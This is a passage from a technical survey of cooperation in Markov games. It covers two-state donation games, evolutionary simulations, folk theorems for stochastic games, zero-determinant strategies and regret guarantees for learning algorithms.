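| Benefit in the bad state | R | P | S | T | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 0 | −5 | 9 | Stag Hunt |
| 2.5 | 10 | 0 | −5 | 13 | Prisoner's dilemma |

With the lower benefit, greed disappears and only fear remains, although both stage games are still prisoner's dilemmas. Fear remains because a co-player who always defects keeps the game in the bad state whatever the other player does, so cooperating alone costs $c$ and achieves nothing. Geng and colleagues prove that mutual defection is stable at every discount factor when agents rarely explore.

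In the repeated game, the benefit is the same in every round, so $b_A - b_B$ is zero and unconditional cooperation is never stable. The two-state game also has a conditional strategy of cooperating only in the good state. Under this strategy, once someone defects, both players defect forever, so the bad state records the past defection, which grim trigger otherwise needs memory to do. Geng and colleagues derive all the conditions below for agents that almost never explore.

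| Game | Strategy of both players | Stable when | Threshold for $c = 1$, $b = b_A = 3$, $b_B = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Always cooperate | never | none |
| Repeated | Grim trigger | $\gamma > c/b$ | 0.33 |
| Repeated | Win-stay lose-shift | $\gamma > c/(b-c)$ | 0.50 |
| Two-state | Cooperate in both states | $\gamma > c/(b_A - b_B)$ | 0.67 |
| Two-state | Cooperate only in the good state | $\gamma > c/b_A$ | 0.33 |

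The last condition does not contain $b_B$, so two patient players can still cooperate when $b_B = 2.5$, provided they stop cooperating after a defection.

Exploration changes these thresholds. If each agent acts at random on 10 per cent of steps, the threshold for cooperating in both states rises from 0.67 to 0.74, because a player's cooperation then preserves the good state only if the co-player happens to cooperate too, and the good state is worth more only if the co-player cooperates again once there. Cooperating only in the good state now also has an upper limit, and is stable for discount factors between about 0.38 and 0.96. Above 0.96, a player stuck in the bad state does better to keep cooperating until the co-player cooperates by chance and the good state returns. In simulations with $b_A = 5$, $b_B = 2$ and a discount factor of 0.999, Q-learners consistently learned to cooperate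 in both states after starting out defecting.

Cooperation in both states is harder to sustain in a large group, even for patient players. Geng and colleagues also analyse a public goods game in which $k$ players may each contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared equally. The multiplier is 2.8 in the good state and 1.2 in the bad one. The chance of decline equals the fraction of players who defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0.625, cooperation in both states is stable when $k < 2.8 + 1.6\gamma$, so even almost perfectly patient players can sustain it only in groups of up to four. In a larger group, a lone defector is less likely to trigger a decline, and any decline lasts only one step because everyone then cooperates again. If the players cooperate only in the good state, a decline is permanent, and sufficiently patient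 players can sustain cooperation in that state in a group of any size. The condition becomes $k < 2.8 + 1.8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which ten players meet once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.8.

### When no state is a dilemma

Changing states can also create a dilemma where the stage game has none. In an invented example, two players share a resource that is either full or empty. While it is full, a player earns 2 by taking from it and 1 by holding back, whatever the other does. The stage game has no conflict, because taking is best for each player and doesn't affect the other's immediate payoff. But taking can empty the resource, with probability 0.2 per step if one player takes and 0.6 if both do. It stays full if neither takes. An empty resource yields nothing and refills with probability 0.2 per step.

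Compare two fixed policies, always taking and always holding back. Let $r$ be a player's income per step while the resource is full, and $e$ the probability that it empties. The values of the two states satisfy

$$V_{\text{full}} = r + \gamma\left[(1-e)V_{\text{full}} + e\,V_{\text{empty}}\right], \qquad V_{\text{empty}} = \gamma\left[0.2\,V_{\text{full}} + 0.8\,V_{\text{empty}}\right].$$

Solving the second equation for $V_{\text{empty}}$ and substituting it into the first gives

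$$V_{\text{full}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma} \times \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\gamma e}{1 - 0.8\gamma}}.$$

A taker's discounted return is what the income would be worth if the resource never ran out, multiplied by the discounted share of time for which the resource is full. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a lone taker gets $20/(1 + 3.21 \times 0.2) = 12.17$.

| Payoff | Own policy | Co-player's policy | $r$ | $e$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.5$ |
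|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | hold back | hold back | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| P | take | take | 2 | 0.6 | 6.83 | 2.67 |
| S | hold back | take | 1 | 0.2 | 6.09 | 1.71 |
| T | take | hold back | 2 | 0.2 | 12.17 | 3.43 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by taking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back. The remaining condition, 2R > T + S, also holds, since 2R is 20 and T + S is 18.26. At 0.5, the dilemma disappears. Players this impatient lose little when the resource runs out later, so mutual taking is worth more to them than mutual restraint.

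Mutual restraint earns the pair more than mutual taking once the discount factor exceeds 0.71. But up to 0.83, the pair earns more in total when exactly one of them takes than when both show restraint, so all four inequalities hold only above 0.83.

If the resource refills more slowly, with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, the dilemma disappears again when players are patient enough. At $\gamma = 0.95$, R is 20, T is 17.31, S is 8.66 and P is 8.11, so holding back is better whatever the other player does. The dilemma exists only for discount factors between about 0.77 and 0.91. In that range, players care enough about the future to want the resource preserved, but each still gains by taking because the other bears part of the damage. Above that range, a player's own share of the damage outweighs the gain from taking.

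Patience therefore has two roles in a Markov game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, R, P, S and T are fixed, so the discount factor determines only whether the players' responses to each other can sustain cooperation. In a Markov game, it also determines R, P, S and T. In the original resource game at $\gamma = 0.9$, patience both creates the dilemma and makes a threat effective. If both players hold back until one takes, and from then on both take whenever they can, the first to take earns 2 at once and 5.71 in expected discounted value afterwards. This total of 7.71 is less than the 10 from continued restraint.

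Experiments on patience are hard to interpret because raising the discount factor in a Markov game may also change which kind of game the agents face. Greater patience can even make defection more attractive, as it may have done in Gathering.

### Does cooperation evolve?

The calculations so far test whether players who already cooperate have a reason to stop. Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, asked whether cooperation would spread in a population that starts without it. They simulated 100 players, each with a memory-one strategy that could also depend on the current state. Every player played a long game against every other, and one move in a thousand was an error. From time to time, one player compared its average payoff with another's, and the higher the other's payoff, the more likely the first player was to copy its strategy. Occasionally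 a player switched to a random strategy instead, but no player planned ahead or calculated an equilibrium.

In the main two-player case, cooperating cost 1 and gave a benefit of 2 in the good state and 1.2 in the bad one, with the same transitions as in Geng and colleagues' game. For comparison, Hilbe and colleagues ran two ordinary repeated games, one with a benefit of 2 in every round and one with 1.2. Neither produced much cooperation, whereas the population in the changing game moved quickly to almost full cooperation. A four-player public goods game with multipliers of 1.6 and 1.2 gave a similar result.

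Win-stay lose-shift was the strategy behind this success. Suppose that two players use it and one of them defects once:

1. In the first round, the defector earns the full benefit $b_A = 2$.
2. The state is now bad, and both players defect and earn 0.
3. Both resume cooperation, but mutual defection has kept the game in the bad state, so each earns only $b_B - c = 0.2$.
4. The game is back in the good state, with both players cooperating.

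The defector earns 2.2 over the first three rounds and would have earned 3 by cooperating. In general, the defection brings no gain when $2b_A - b_B \geq 2c$. In a repeated game with a constant benefit $b$, cooperation is fully restored after two rounds, and the condition is $b \geq 2c$. Hilbe and colleagues explain that a defector in the changing game loses first because the co-player stops cooperating and then because cooperation is worth less.

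Changing states lower the benefit at which win-stay lose-shift becomes stable from 2 to 1.6. The main case uses a benefit of 2, exactly the threshold for the repeated game played only in the good state, so the contrast in that case comes from a favourable choice of numbers. When Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit in the good state, the advantage of the changing game was largest between about 1.5 and 2.5. With much lower benefits, cooperation failed in all three games, and with much higher ones, it also evolved in the game played only in the good state.

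The main case had no discounting, and the discount factor was then varied as a check. At low values, cooperation failed in all three games. Between 0.9 and 0.99 it was substantial in all of them, mostly thanks to grim trigger, because games of 10 to 100 rounds usually ended before anyone made a mistake. At still higher values, games were long enough for mistakes to set off permanent defection, so cooperation fell in the two repeated games and continued only in the game with changing states.

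### Which transition rules help, and which harm?

Hilbe and colleagues compared all eight rules in which the number of cooperators alone determines the next of two states. Let $q_{CC}$ and $q_{DD}$ be the probabilities of being in the good state after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. With no discounting, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium when

$$(2q_{CC} - q_{DD})\,b_A + (1 - 2q_{CC} + q_{DD})\,b_B \;\geq\; 2c.$$

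The condition does not depend on which state follows a lone defection, because both players then defect for one round and move to the state that follows mutual defection. Each row of the table therefore covers two of the eight rules. With the payoffs from the main case, the left side of the condition must be at least 2.

| State after mutual cooperation | State after mutual defection | Left side of the condition | Did cooperation evolve? |
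|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 2.8 | Yes |
| Good | Good | 2.0 | No |
| Bad | Bad | 1.2 | No |
| Bad | Good | 0.4 | No |

Players spent most of their time in the good state under six of the eight rules, but cooperated under only two of them. A population can therefore stay mostly in the good state without cooperating, for example when mutual defection leads straight back to it. Even the rules in the second row supported cooperation once the benefit in the good state was high enough, but those in the last two rows never did.

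The severity of the damage matters too. In another experiment, four players moved among five states according to how many of them had cooperated.

| Effect of defection | Multiplier after 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 players cooperate | Cooperation rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 0.54 |
| Gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% | 0.46 |
| Delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% | 0.40 |
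| None | 1.6 in every state | 15% | 0.09 |

The players earned most in the harshest environment, because the threat of damage kept them cooperating, and least when the multiplier was always high. "Delayed" here means that the multiplier falls only when all four players defect. In a variant where it took several rounds of mutual defection to reach the worst state, immediate damage still gave the best results. Games where harm builds up slowly should therefore give a weaker incentive to cooperate than the two-state examples suggest.

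Slow recovery of the good state can help, within limits. In one version, with benefits of 1.9 and 1.4, mutual cooperation restored the good state only with some probability, and payoffs were highest when that probability was intermediate. A longer wait for the good state increases what a player loses by defecting, but if the good state never returns, the players remain in a state where the benefit is too small to sustain cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues also studied a game that could end after a defection. A higher risk of ending led to more cooperation, but payoffs peaked at a small risk because accidental defections could also end the game.

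Some transition rules reward the defector directly. Hilbe and colleagues construct a game in which the first player to defect while the other cooperates moves the game permanently into a state that favours the defector. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game, no matter how patient the players are, so the folk theorem for repeated games does not extend to every Markov game.

Whether feedback helps can depend on the type of dilemma. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) modelled players on a network who each had a fixed action and copied successful neighbours. Switching between games helped cooperation in donation games, the type used by Geng and colleagues, but not in two-player public goods games or in the snowdrift game, a form of Chicken in which cooperators share the cost. These players could not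 respond to past moves or to the current state, unlike those in the four-player public goods games where Hilbe and colleagues found a benefit. The results are therefore compatible, but they are a reason not to generalise from the donation game alone.

Zhang and colleagues also considered games that change regardless of what the players do. In that case, spending more time in the most profitable game always helps cooperation. Players can't lose the good state by defecting, so making the environment richer doesn't remove a deterrent.

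### Do players need to see the state?

Players in these evolutionary models usually know which state they are in, whereas agents in a grid world may see only part of it. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compared populations that could observe the state with populations that could not. In one of its games, any defection in the good state moved the players to the bad state for one round, after which they automatically returned to the good state. Cooperation produced a benefit of 1.8 in the good state and 1.3 in the bad state, and reduced the cooperator's own payoff by 1. Informed players learned to cooperate consistently, while uninformed players mostly defected.

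The difference came from a strategy that only informed players could use. After a defection, players using it withheld cooperation when the good state returned and cooperated again in the bad state, so the defector lost a valuable round. This strategy is an equilibrium when $2b_A - b_B \geq 2c$, which holds here because the left side is 2.3. Uninformed players could sustain cooperation only with ordinary win-stay lose-shift, which in this game requires a benefit of more than 2 in the good state.

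Information can also reduce cooperation. Kleshnina and colleagues changed one transition so that players left the bad state only if at least one of them cooperated. Both populations then cooperated most of the time, but the uninformed one cooperated more. In a game with slow recovery, uninformed players settled on win-stay lose-shift, whereas informed players often adopted a variant that stops cooperating if mutual cooperation has not yet restored the good state, which defectors could exploit. Information rarely reduced cooperation among the 64 games with two states and deterministic transitions. It made no difference in 21 of them and increased cooperation in a clear majority of the rest. Where it reduced cooperation, the effect was usually small.

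### Getting from defection to cooperation

An incentive to keep cooperating does not guarantee that learners will start cooperating. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) examines learners in a prisoner's dilemma where any defection leads to a state that pays nothing. The threat of moving to that state can stabilise cooperation once players are cooperating, but learners whose policies are close to mutual defection tend to stay there. More exploration helps cooperation recover.

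Random variation in learners' experience can also help them move from defection to cooperation. Geng and colleagues trained Q-learners on batches of experience in a one-shot Stag Hunt, starting from mutual defection. Smaller batches gave noisier estimates of each action's value, and the learners switched to cooperation sooner. The two-state donation game has long-run payoffs like those of a Stag Hunt when cooperation in both states is stable, so noise plausibly explains how agents escaped defection there too. If so, exploration raises the discount factor needed for stable cooperation but also gives defectors a chance to discover the benefits of cooperating.

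## When does the threat of retaliation stop working?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only thing that can deter a defector is what the other player does next. The folk theorem shows how much this threat can achieve. It depends on a player's *minmax value*, the lowest payoff that the co-players can force on a player who responds as well as possible:

$$\underline{v}_i = \min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

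Here $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the co-players' actions, which they may choose at random. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the minmax value is 1, which a player can secure by defecting. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved that in any two-player repeated game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs above their minmax values. With three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward players for having punished someone.

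The argument is short if payoffs are averages, meaning the discounted sum multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that earning 3 in every round is worth 3. Suppose a plan pays player $i$ an amount $v_i$ per round, and $M$ is the highest entry in that player's payoff table. A player who deviates gets at most $M$ once and, if the co-players punish forever, at most the minmax value afterwards. Deviating does not pay when

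$$v_i \;\geq\; (1-\gamma)M + \gamma\,\underline{v}_i \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma \;\geq\; \frac{M - v_i}{M - \underline{v}_i}.$$

For mutual cooperation, this gives $(4-3)/(4-1) = 1/3$, the threshold for grim trigger.

The players must also be willing to carry out the threat. In some games, punishing leaves the punisher worse off than ignoring the offence. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having both minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original plan. If either fails to punish, the count starts again. The punishment is the same whatever led to it, and it is always available because the players face the same game after any history as they did at the start.

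In a Markov game, the minmax value depends on the state. Write $\underline{v}_i(s)$ for the lowest average payoff that the co-players can force on player $i$ from state $s$, where all players now choose whole policies. If a deviation in state $s$ pays $r$ at once and leads to state $s'$, the threat of permanent punishment deters it when

$$v_i(s) \;\geq\; (1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,\underline{v}_i(s').$$

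As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the immediate gain stops mattering and the condition reduces to comparing $v_i(s)$ with $\underline{v}_i(s')$. If the deviator can secure more in the new state than it was getting from cooperation, the threat of retaliation won't deter it, however patient it is.

### A defection that disarms the other player

This happens in Hilbe and colleagues' game where the first lone defector gains a permanent advantage. A similar game with invented payoffs shows how large the advantage must be. Two players begin in an open state, where they play the usual prisoner's dilemma. The state stays open if both cooperate or both defect. If only one defects, that player captures the game permanently. From then on, the captor gets $x$ per round and the victim gets 0.5, whatever either does.

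Cooperating forever is worth 3 per round, and defecting is worth 4 once and $x$ afterwards. Cooperation is therefore stable when $\gamma \geq 1/(4-x)$.

| Captor's payoff per round, $x$ | Discount factor needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 or more | none is high enough |

The threat of retaliation fails when capture both protects the defector from retaliation and pays at least as well as cooperation. Irreversibility alone does not undermine cooperation. At $x = 1$, the captor ends up with exactly what grim trigger would have imposed, and at $x = 0$, the environment leaves the captor worse off than the co-player could.

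At $x = 3.5$, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation is feasible and pays 3, well above the minmax value of 1 in the open state. Someone who applied the repeated-game theorem to the open state would wrongly conclude that patient players can cooperate, because they would overlook that the captor's minmax value is 3.5 after the capture.

The speed of the change matters too. Suppose that a lone defection leads to capture only with probability $q$, and that otherwise the victim has time to retaliate and both players defect from then on. With $x = 3.5$, the defector expects $1 + 2.5q$ per round after the first, and cooperation is stable when $\gamma \geq 1/(3 - 2.5q)$. This threshold is 0.36 for $q = 0.1$ and 0.57 for $q = 0.5$. When $q$ is 0.8 or more, no discount factor is high enough.

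### When the folk theorem survives

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, showed that very patient players in many Markov games can sustain the same range of outcomes as in a repeated game, even though they have many more ways to deviate. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, summarise the assumptions:

- The set of feasible long-run payoffs does not depend on the starting state.
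- Nor do the players' long-run minmax values.
- The set of feasible payoffs has full dimension, which for two players means that it covers an area and is not just a line.

The capture game violates the first two conditions. The two-state donation game from the previous section satisfies all three, although its payoffs change with the state. The players can reach the good state from either state by both cooperating, and a player facing a permanent defector can secure exactly 0 in both states.

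Later versions often replace the first two assumptions with a condition on the transitions. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) calls a game irreducible if no single player can prevent any state from being reached. In the proof, the players follow a plan based only on the state until the game returns to its current state, and they are rewarded or punished only then. Irreducibility ensures that the other players can bring about this return even if one player tries to prevent it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state donation game, one player can block the good state by always defecting, yet Dutta's assumptions hold.

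Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game can be the first round of a Markov game that then moves to a state it never leaves. So the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game in which players won't cooperate, no matter how patient they are.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto's theorem also covers players who see only a public signal of each other's actions. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) shows that the state can serve as that signal. In its example, only one player acts at a time, and the other never sees the action. The acting player chooses between a selfish action, which gives both players 1, and a generous one, which gives the acting player nothing and the other player 3. The acting player keeps the turn with probability 0.1 after a selfish action and 0.9 after a generous one.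 Handing over the turn too often is therefore evidence of selfishness, and patient players can sustain an average of 1.5 each. If both actions had the same effect on the turn, nobody could detect selfishness, and the only equilibrium would give each player 1.

All these results concern players whose discount factor approaches 1 while the speed of the game stays fixed. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, instead let the players act more and more often while the state changes at the same rate per unit of time. They don't require irreducibility, and the payoffs that players can sustain usually depend on the starting state. They also show that a plan can give every player more than the minmax value after every history and still not be sustainable. Their test compares each payoff with punishments built only from later payoffs that themselves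 pass the test. Their setting is more favourable to retaliation because, as in the capture game with a small $q$, the victim can respond before the state is likely to change.

Without such assumptions, equilibrium payoffs may not converge as players become more patient. Renault and Ziliotto construct a two-player game in which the players share a total payoff of 1 per round. Each can secure a half by opting out, so they continue only if they can split the total exactly equally. They can do this only if one player takes everything for $N$ rounds and the other takes everything afterwards, which gives equal shares only when $\gamma^N = 1/2$. For discount factors that satisfy this, such as 0.7071 ($N = 2$) or about 0.9931 ($N = 100$), both get a half in some equilibrium. Between consecutive values of this kind, the second player gets nothing in every equilibrium, and this alternation continues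 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

If players observe the state, the payoffs from stationary equilibria, in which actions depend only on the current state, converge as players become more patient. When players receive only a public signal of the state, Renault and Ziliotto give an example in which all equilibrium payoffs lie between 0.25 and 0.35 for some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for others. This effect persists under small changes to the payoffs.

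Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player Markov game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, which a single pair of strategies approximately sustains when both players are patient enough, that is, at all sufficiently high discount factors. The existence of such payoffs for three or more players is also an open problem, according to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026).

### Punishing in the next playing

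Knowing that a cooperative equilibrium exists does not tell anyone how to play it. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, turn the folk theorem into a procedure for two players who know the rules of a Markov game and play it over and over from the same starting state. It looks for the plan that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their minmax values:

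1. For each player, solve the game in which the co-player cares only about keeping that player's payoff down. This gives the player's minmax value, a defensive strategy that guarantees it, and an attack strategy for the co-player.
2. Treat the pair as a single decision-maker, and find the joint plan that is best for player 1 and the one that is best for player 2.
3. If a player's own favourite plan still gives that player the smaller gain, use that plan and skip to step 6.
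4. Otherwise, choose weights for the two players' payoffs that make the two plans score equally. Find the best joint plan under these weights, and use it to replace whichever old plan favours the same player. Repeat until the remaining room for improvement is small enough.
5. Alternate between the two final plans from one playing to the next, in the proportion that makes the gains equal.
6. If a player departs from the plan, the co-player uses the attack strategy in later playings.

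If there is no mutual gain to protect, both players use their defensive strategies. Each pass through step 4 at least halves the area in which a better plan could lie, so the search needs few passes. The total running time grows only polynomially with the required accuracy, the size of the rewards and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

One of the test games is a prisoner's dilemma on a grid. Each player can reach a shared goal in the centre in two steps or a private goal at the side in three. A goal pays 100, each move costs 1, and the round ends as soon as anyone scores. If both rush to the centre, each has an even chance of getting there first. Two methods that plan each round in isolation chose to rush to the centre and earned 46.5 per player, while the folk-theorem algorithm earned 88.8. In the algorithm's solution, one player waits next to the central goal until the other is ready to score, and they swap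 roles in the next round. This is slightly better than both players going to the sides, which is what Munoz de Cote and Littman had expected.

A player who breaks this agreement and enters the centre early ends the episode, so the co-player can retaliate only in the next one. If every episode starts from the same state, the Markov game becomes a repeated game in which players choose whole policies instead of single actions. Even the capture game with $x = 3.5$ would then allow cooperation, because a captor would profit in one episode and then face defection from the start of every later one.

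A single long episode has no such restart. Lerer and Peysakhovich draw this contrast and give a sufficient condition for punishment to work within one episode. In every state, the deviator's loss from switching from mutual cooperation to mutual defection must exceed the largest possible one-step gain divided by the discount factor. The capture game fails this test because the switch makes no difference after a capture. Checking every state is impractical in a large grid world, and an agent that relies on retaliation may not notice that it has entered a state where its threat no longer works.

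### Enforcing a relation between the payoffs

Retaliation normally works by making cooperation the co-player's best choice. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a memory-one player, who responds only to the previous round, can also fix a linear relation between the two long-run payoffs, whatever the co-player does. They called these strategies zero-determinant because their proof sets a matrix determinant to zero. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (Nakamura and Ueda, 2026) uses a shorter argument due to Ethan Akin.

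Let $p_{CC}, p_{CD}, p_{DC}$ and $p_{DD}$ be player 1's probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, with player 1's own action first. Let $w_{CC}$ and so on be the long-run shares of rounds with each outcome. Player 1 cooperates in a share $w_{CC} + w_{CD}$ of all rounds. Averaging the probabilities over the previous round's outcomes must give the same share, so

$$(p_{CC}-1)\,w_{CC} + (p_{CD}-1)\,w_{CD} + p_{DC}\,w_{DC} + p_{DD}\,w_{DD} = 0.$$

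This equation holds even if the co-player changes the shares. Long-run payoffs are averages of the table's entries, weighted by the same shares. So if player 1 sets each outcome's coefficient, four in all, to $\alpha u_1 + \beta u_2 + \kappa$, the long-run payoffs $U_1$ and $U_2$ must satisfy $\alpha U_1 + \beta U_2 + \kappa = 0$.

For tit-for-tat, the coefficients are 0, −1, 1 and 0. The payoff difference $u_1 - u_2$ is 0, −4, 4 and 0, four times the coefficient in each case, so tit-for-tat forces the two long-run payoffs to be equal. A less friendly player could cooperate with probabilities 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0. This enforces $U_1 - 1 = 2(U_2 - 1)$, so player 1's long-run payoff always exceeds the mutual-defection payoff by twice as much as the co-player's does. The co-player's best response is to cooperate in every round, which gives player 1 about 3.29 and the co-player about 2.14.

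If both players used this extortionate strategy, each would demand twice the other's gain, which is possible only if both gain nothing. *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda and Tanaka, 2018) proves that the relations different players enforce always have a common solution.

*Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) extends zero-determinant strategies to noisy games, and *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) extends them to discounted ones. With discounting, the opening move matters. For example, tit-for-tat loses the first round to a player who always defects and never makes up the difference.

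The derivation matches four coefficients to four pairs of payoffs from a single payoff table. With two states, it would have to match eight outcomes. If the strategy also responds to the current state, the coefficients include the transition probabilities, which the co-player's actions can influence.

Nakamura and Ueda study one of the simplest cases, in which two payoff tables alternate regardless of what the players do and form a prisoner's dilemma only on average. Tit-for-tat does not always equalise payoffs there. In an invented instance, the temptation payoff is 5 for one player and 3 for the other, and the players swap these values every round. All other payoffs are as before. Against tit-for-tat, a co-player can repeat the following cycle:

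| Round | Co-player's temptation | Co-player's action | Tit-for-tat's action | Co-player's payoff | Tit-for-tat's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The co-player averages 2.25 and the tit-for-tat player 1.75. Tit-for-tat answers each defection with one defection, but the co-player defects when defecting is worth 5 and arranges for the retaliation to be worth only 3. Both players would still do better by cooperating throughout, so tit-for-tat still deters defection here, though it no longer guarantees equal payoffs.

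A strategy that accounts for the size of each gain can restore equality in this instance. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after mutual defection. After a co-player's lone defection, it never cooperates if the co-player gained 5 and cooperates with probability 0.4 if the co-player gained 3. After its own lone defection, it always cooperates if it gained 5 and cooperates with probability 0.6 if it gained 3.

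A zero-determinant strategy holds some quantity at zero, such as the difference between the players' payoffs. Nakamura and Ueda prove when such a strategy exists, provided it may depend on the previous state but not the current one. The player needs one action that keeps the quantity at or above zero in every state, whatever the co-player does, and another that keeps it at or below zero. Strategies that also respond to the current state can sometimes succeed when this condition fails, but in some periodic prisoner's dilemmas no fair zero-determinant strategy exists at all. The exact condition for stochastic games in general is unknown.

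*Autocratic Strategies of Multi-State Games* (Palasciano, 2020) allows the players' actions to determine the next state, provided the transitions involve no chance. The strategies it studies fix a chosen combination of the two players' total payoffs, and the range of values they can enforce depends on the state. If the enforcing player has only one usable action in each of a series of states, that player must wait to correct the payoffs, so the strategy must remember as many rounds as the longest such series. The player also has to know the current state and how every combination of actions changes it. In the capture game, no strategy can guarantee equal payoffs, because a player who ever cooperates risks being captured and one who always defects may capture the other.

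### An equilibrium that learners may not find

The folk theorems and the algorithm of Munoz de Cote and Littman assume the rules of the game are known, and the equilibria they describe require each player to know how the other would react. A learner has to discover this by trial and error. If it has never seen cooperation last long enough to be worthwhile, it can't distinguish the punishment that would sustain cooperation from ordinary defection.

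Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium instead of the one with the highest payoffs. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant action has the higher expected payoff against a co-player who is equally likely to take either action. Suppose each player in the two-state donation game commits to always cooperating or always defecting. In the version with Stag Hunt payoffs (R = 10, P = 0, S = −5 and T = 9), the expected payoff against such a co-player is $(10 - 5)/2 = 2.5$ for cooperating and $(9 + 0)/2 = 4.5$ for defecting. Defection is therefore risk-dominant, even though mutual cooperation is stable and has higher payoffs.

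In the simulations where Geng and colleagues' Q-learners learned to cooperate, the benefits were 5 and 2 and the discount factor was 0.999. With a cost of 1, cooperating against an uncertain co-player is worth 1,500 and defecting is worth about 1,002. Cooperation was therefore both an equilibrium and the safer choice, which may partly explain why the learners learned it.

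## Which guarantees for learning algorithms depend on having a single state?

Theorists have proved, for some learning algorithms, where play must end up in any matrix game. The best-known guarantee concerns *regret*: how much more a player would have earned by using one fixed action in every round, if the co-players had still made the same moves. After $T$ rounds, player $i$'s regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{i,T} = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a, a_{-i,t}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_{i,t}, a_{-i,t}).$$

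A learner has *no regret* if this amount, divided by $T$, shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Hedge, one such learner, keeps a weight for each action, raises the weights of actions that would have done well, and plays each action in proportion to its weight. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) note in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that Hedge's regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, even when co-players choose their moves to increase it.

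If every player has no regret, the overall record of play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no player would gain by committing to a fixed action before the joint action is drawn. Every Nash equilibrium meets this definition, but the distribution may also correlate the players' actions, as a traffic light does for drivers.

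With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating against the same move, so a player's regret is the number of rounds in which it cooperated. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates therefore goes to zero, and mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. The guarantee that may fail in a Markov game is one of convergence, which in the prisoner's dilemma means convergence to mutual defection.

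Regret is also misleading when the opponent reciprocates. A player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds earns 300. Defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 400, so the regret is 100. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated, and constant defection would have earned only 103. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that the standard definition of regret is inadequate against opponents who adapt, and that researchers have proposed several alternatives.

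### Treating policies as actions

Foster and colleagues measure regret over whole episodes. A player picks a policy for each episode, and its regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single policy in hindsight, assuming the co-players kept the same policies rather than the same moves. If the 100 rounds are one episode, the comparison now includes tit-for-tat's retaliation. The best reply is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round, which earns 301, so the regret from cooperating throughout falls from 100 to 1.

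Any Markov game can be treated as a large matrix game whose actions are policies, and the old guarantee still holds. The difficulty is the number of policies. A deterministic policy picks one action in each situation the player can distinguish, so with two actions and $k$ situations there are $2^k$ deterministic policies.

| Game and what the player sees | Situations | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
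| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 |
| Repeated game, last joint action | 5 | 32 |
| 100 states, current state only | 100 | $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$ |
| 100 states, current state and last joint action | 400 | $2^{400}$, about $10^{120}$ |

The last row leaves out opening moves. Hedge would need a weight for every policy, which is easy for 32 policies but impossible for $2^{400}$. Learning may still be feasible with that many policies, because Q-learning stores only one number per situation and action, or 800 in the last row. But its convergence proof covers only a single learner in a fixed environment.

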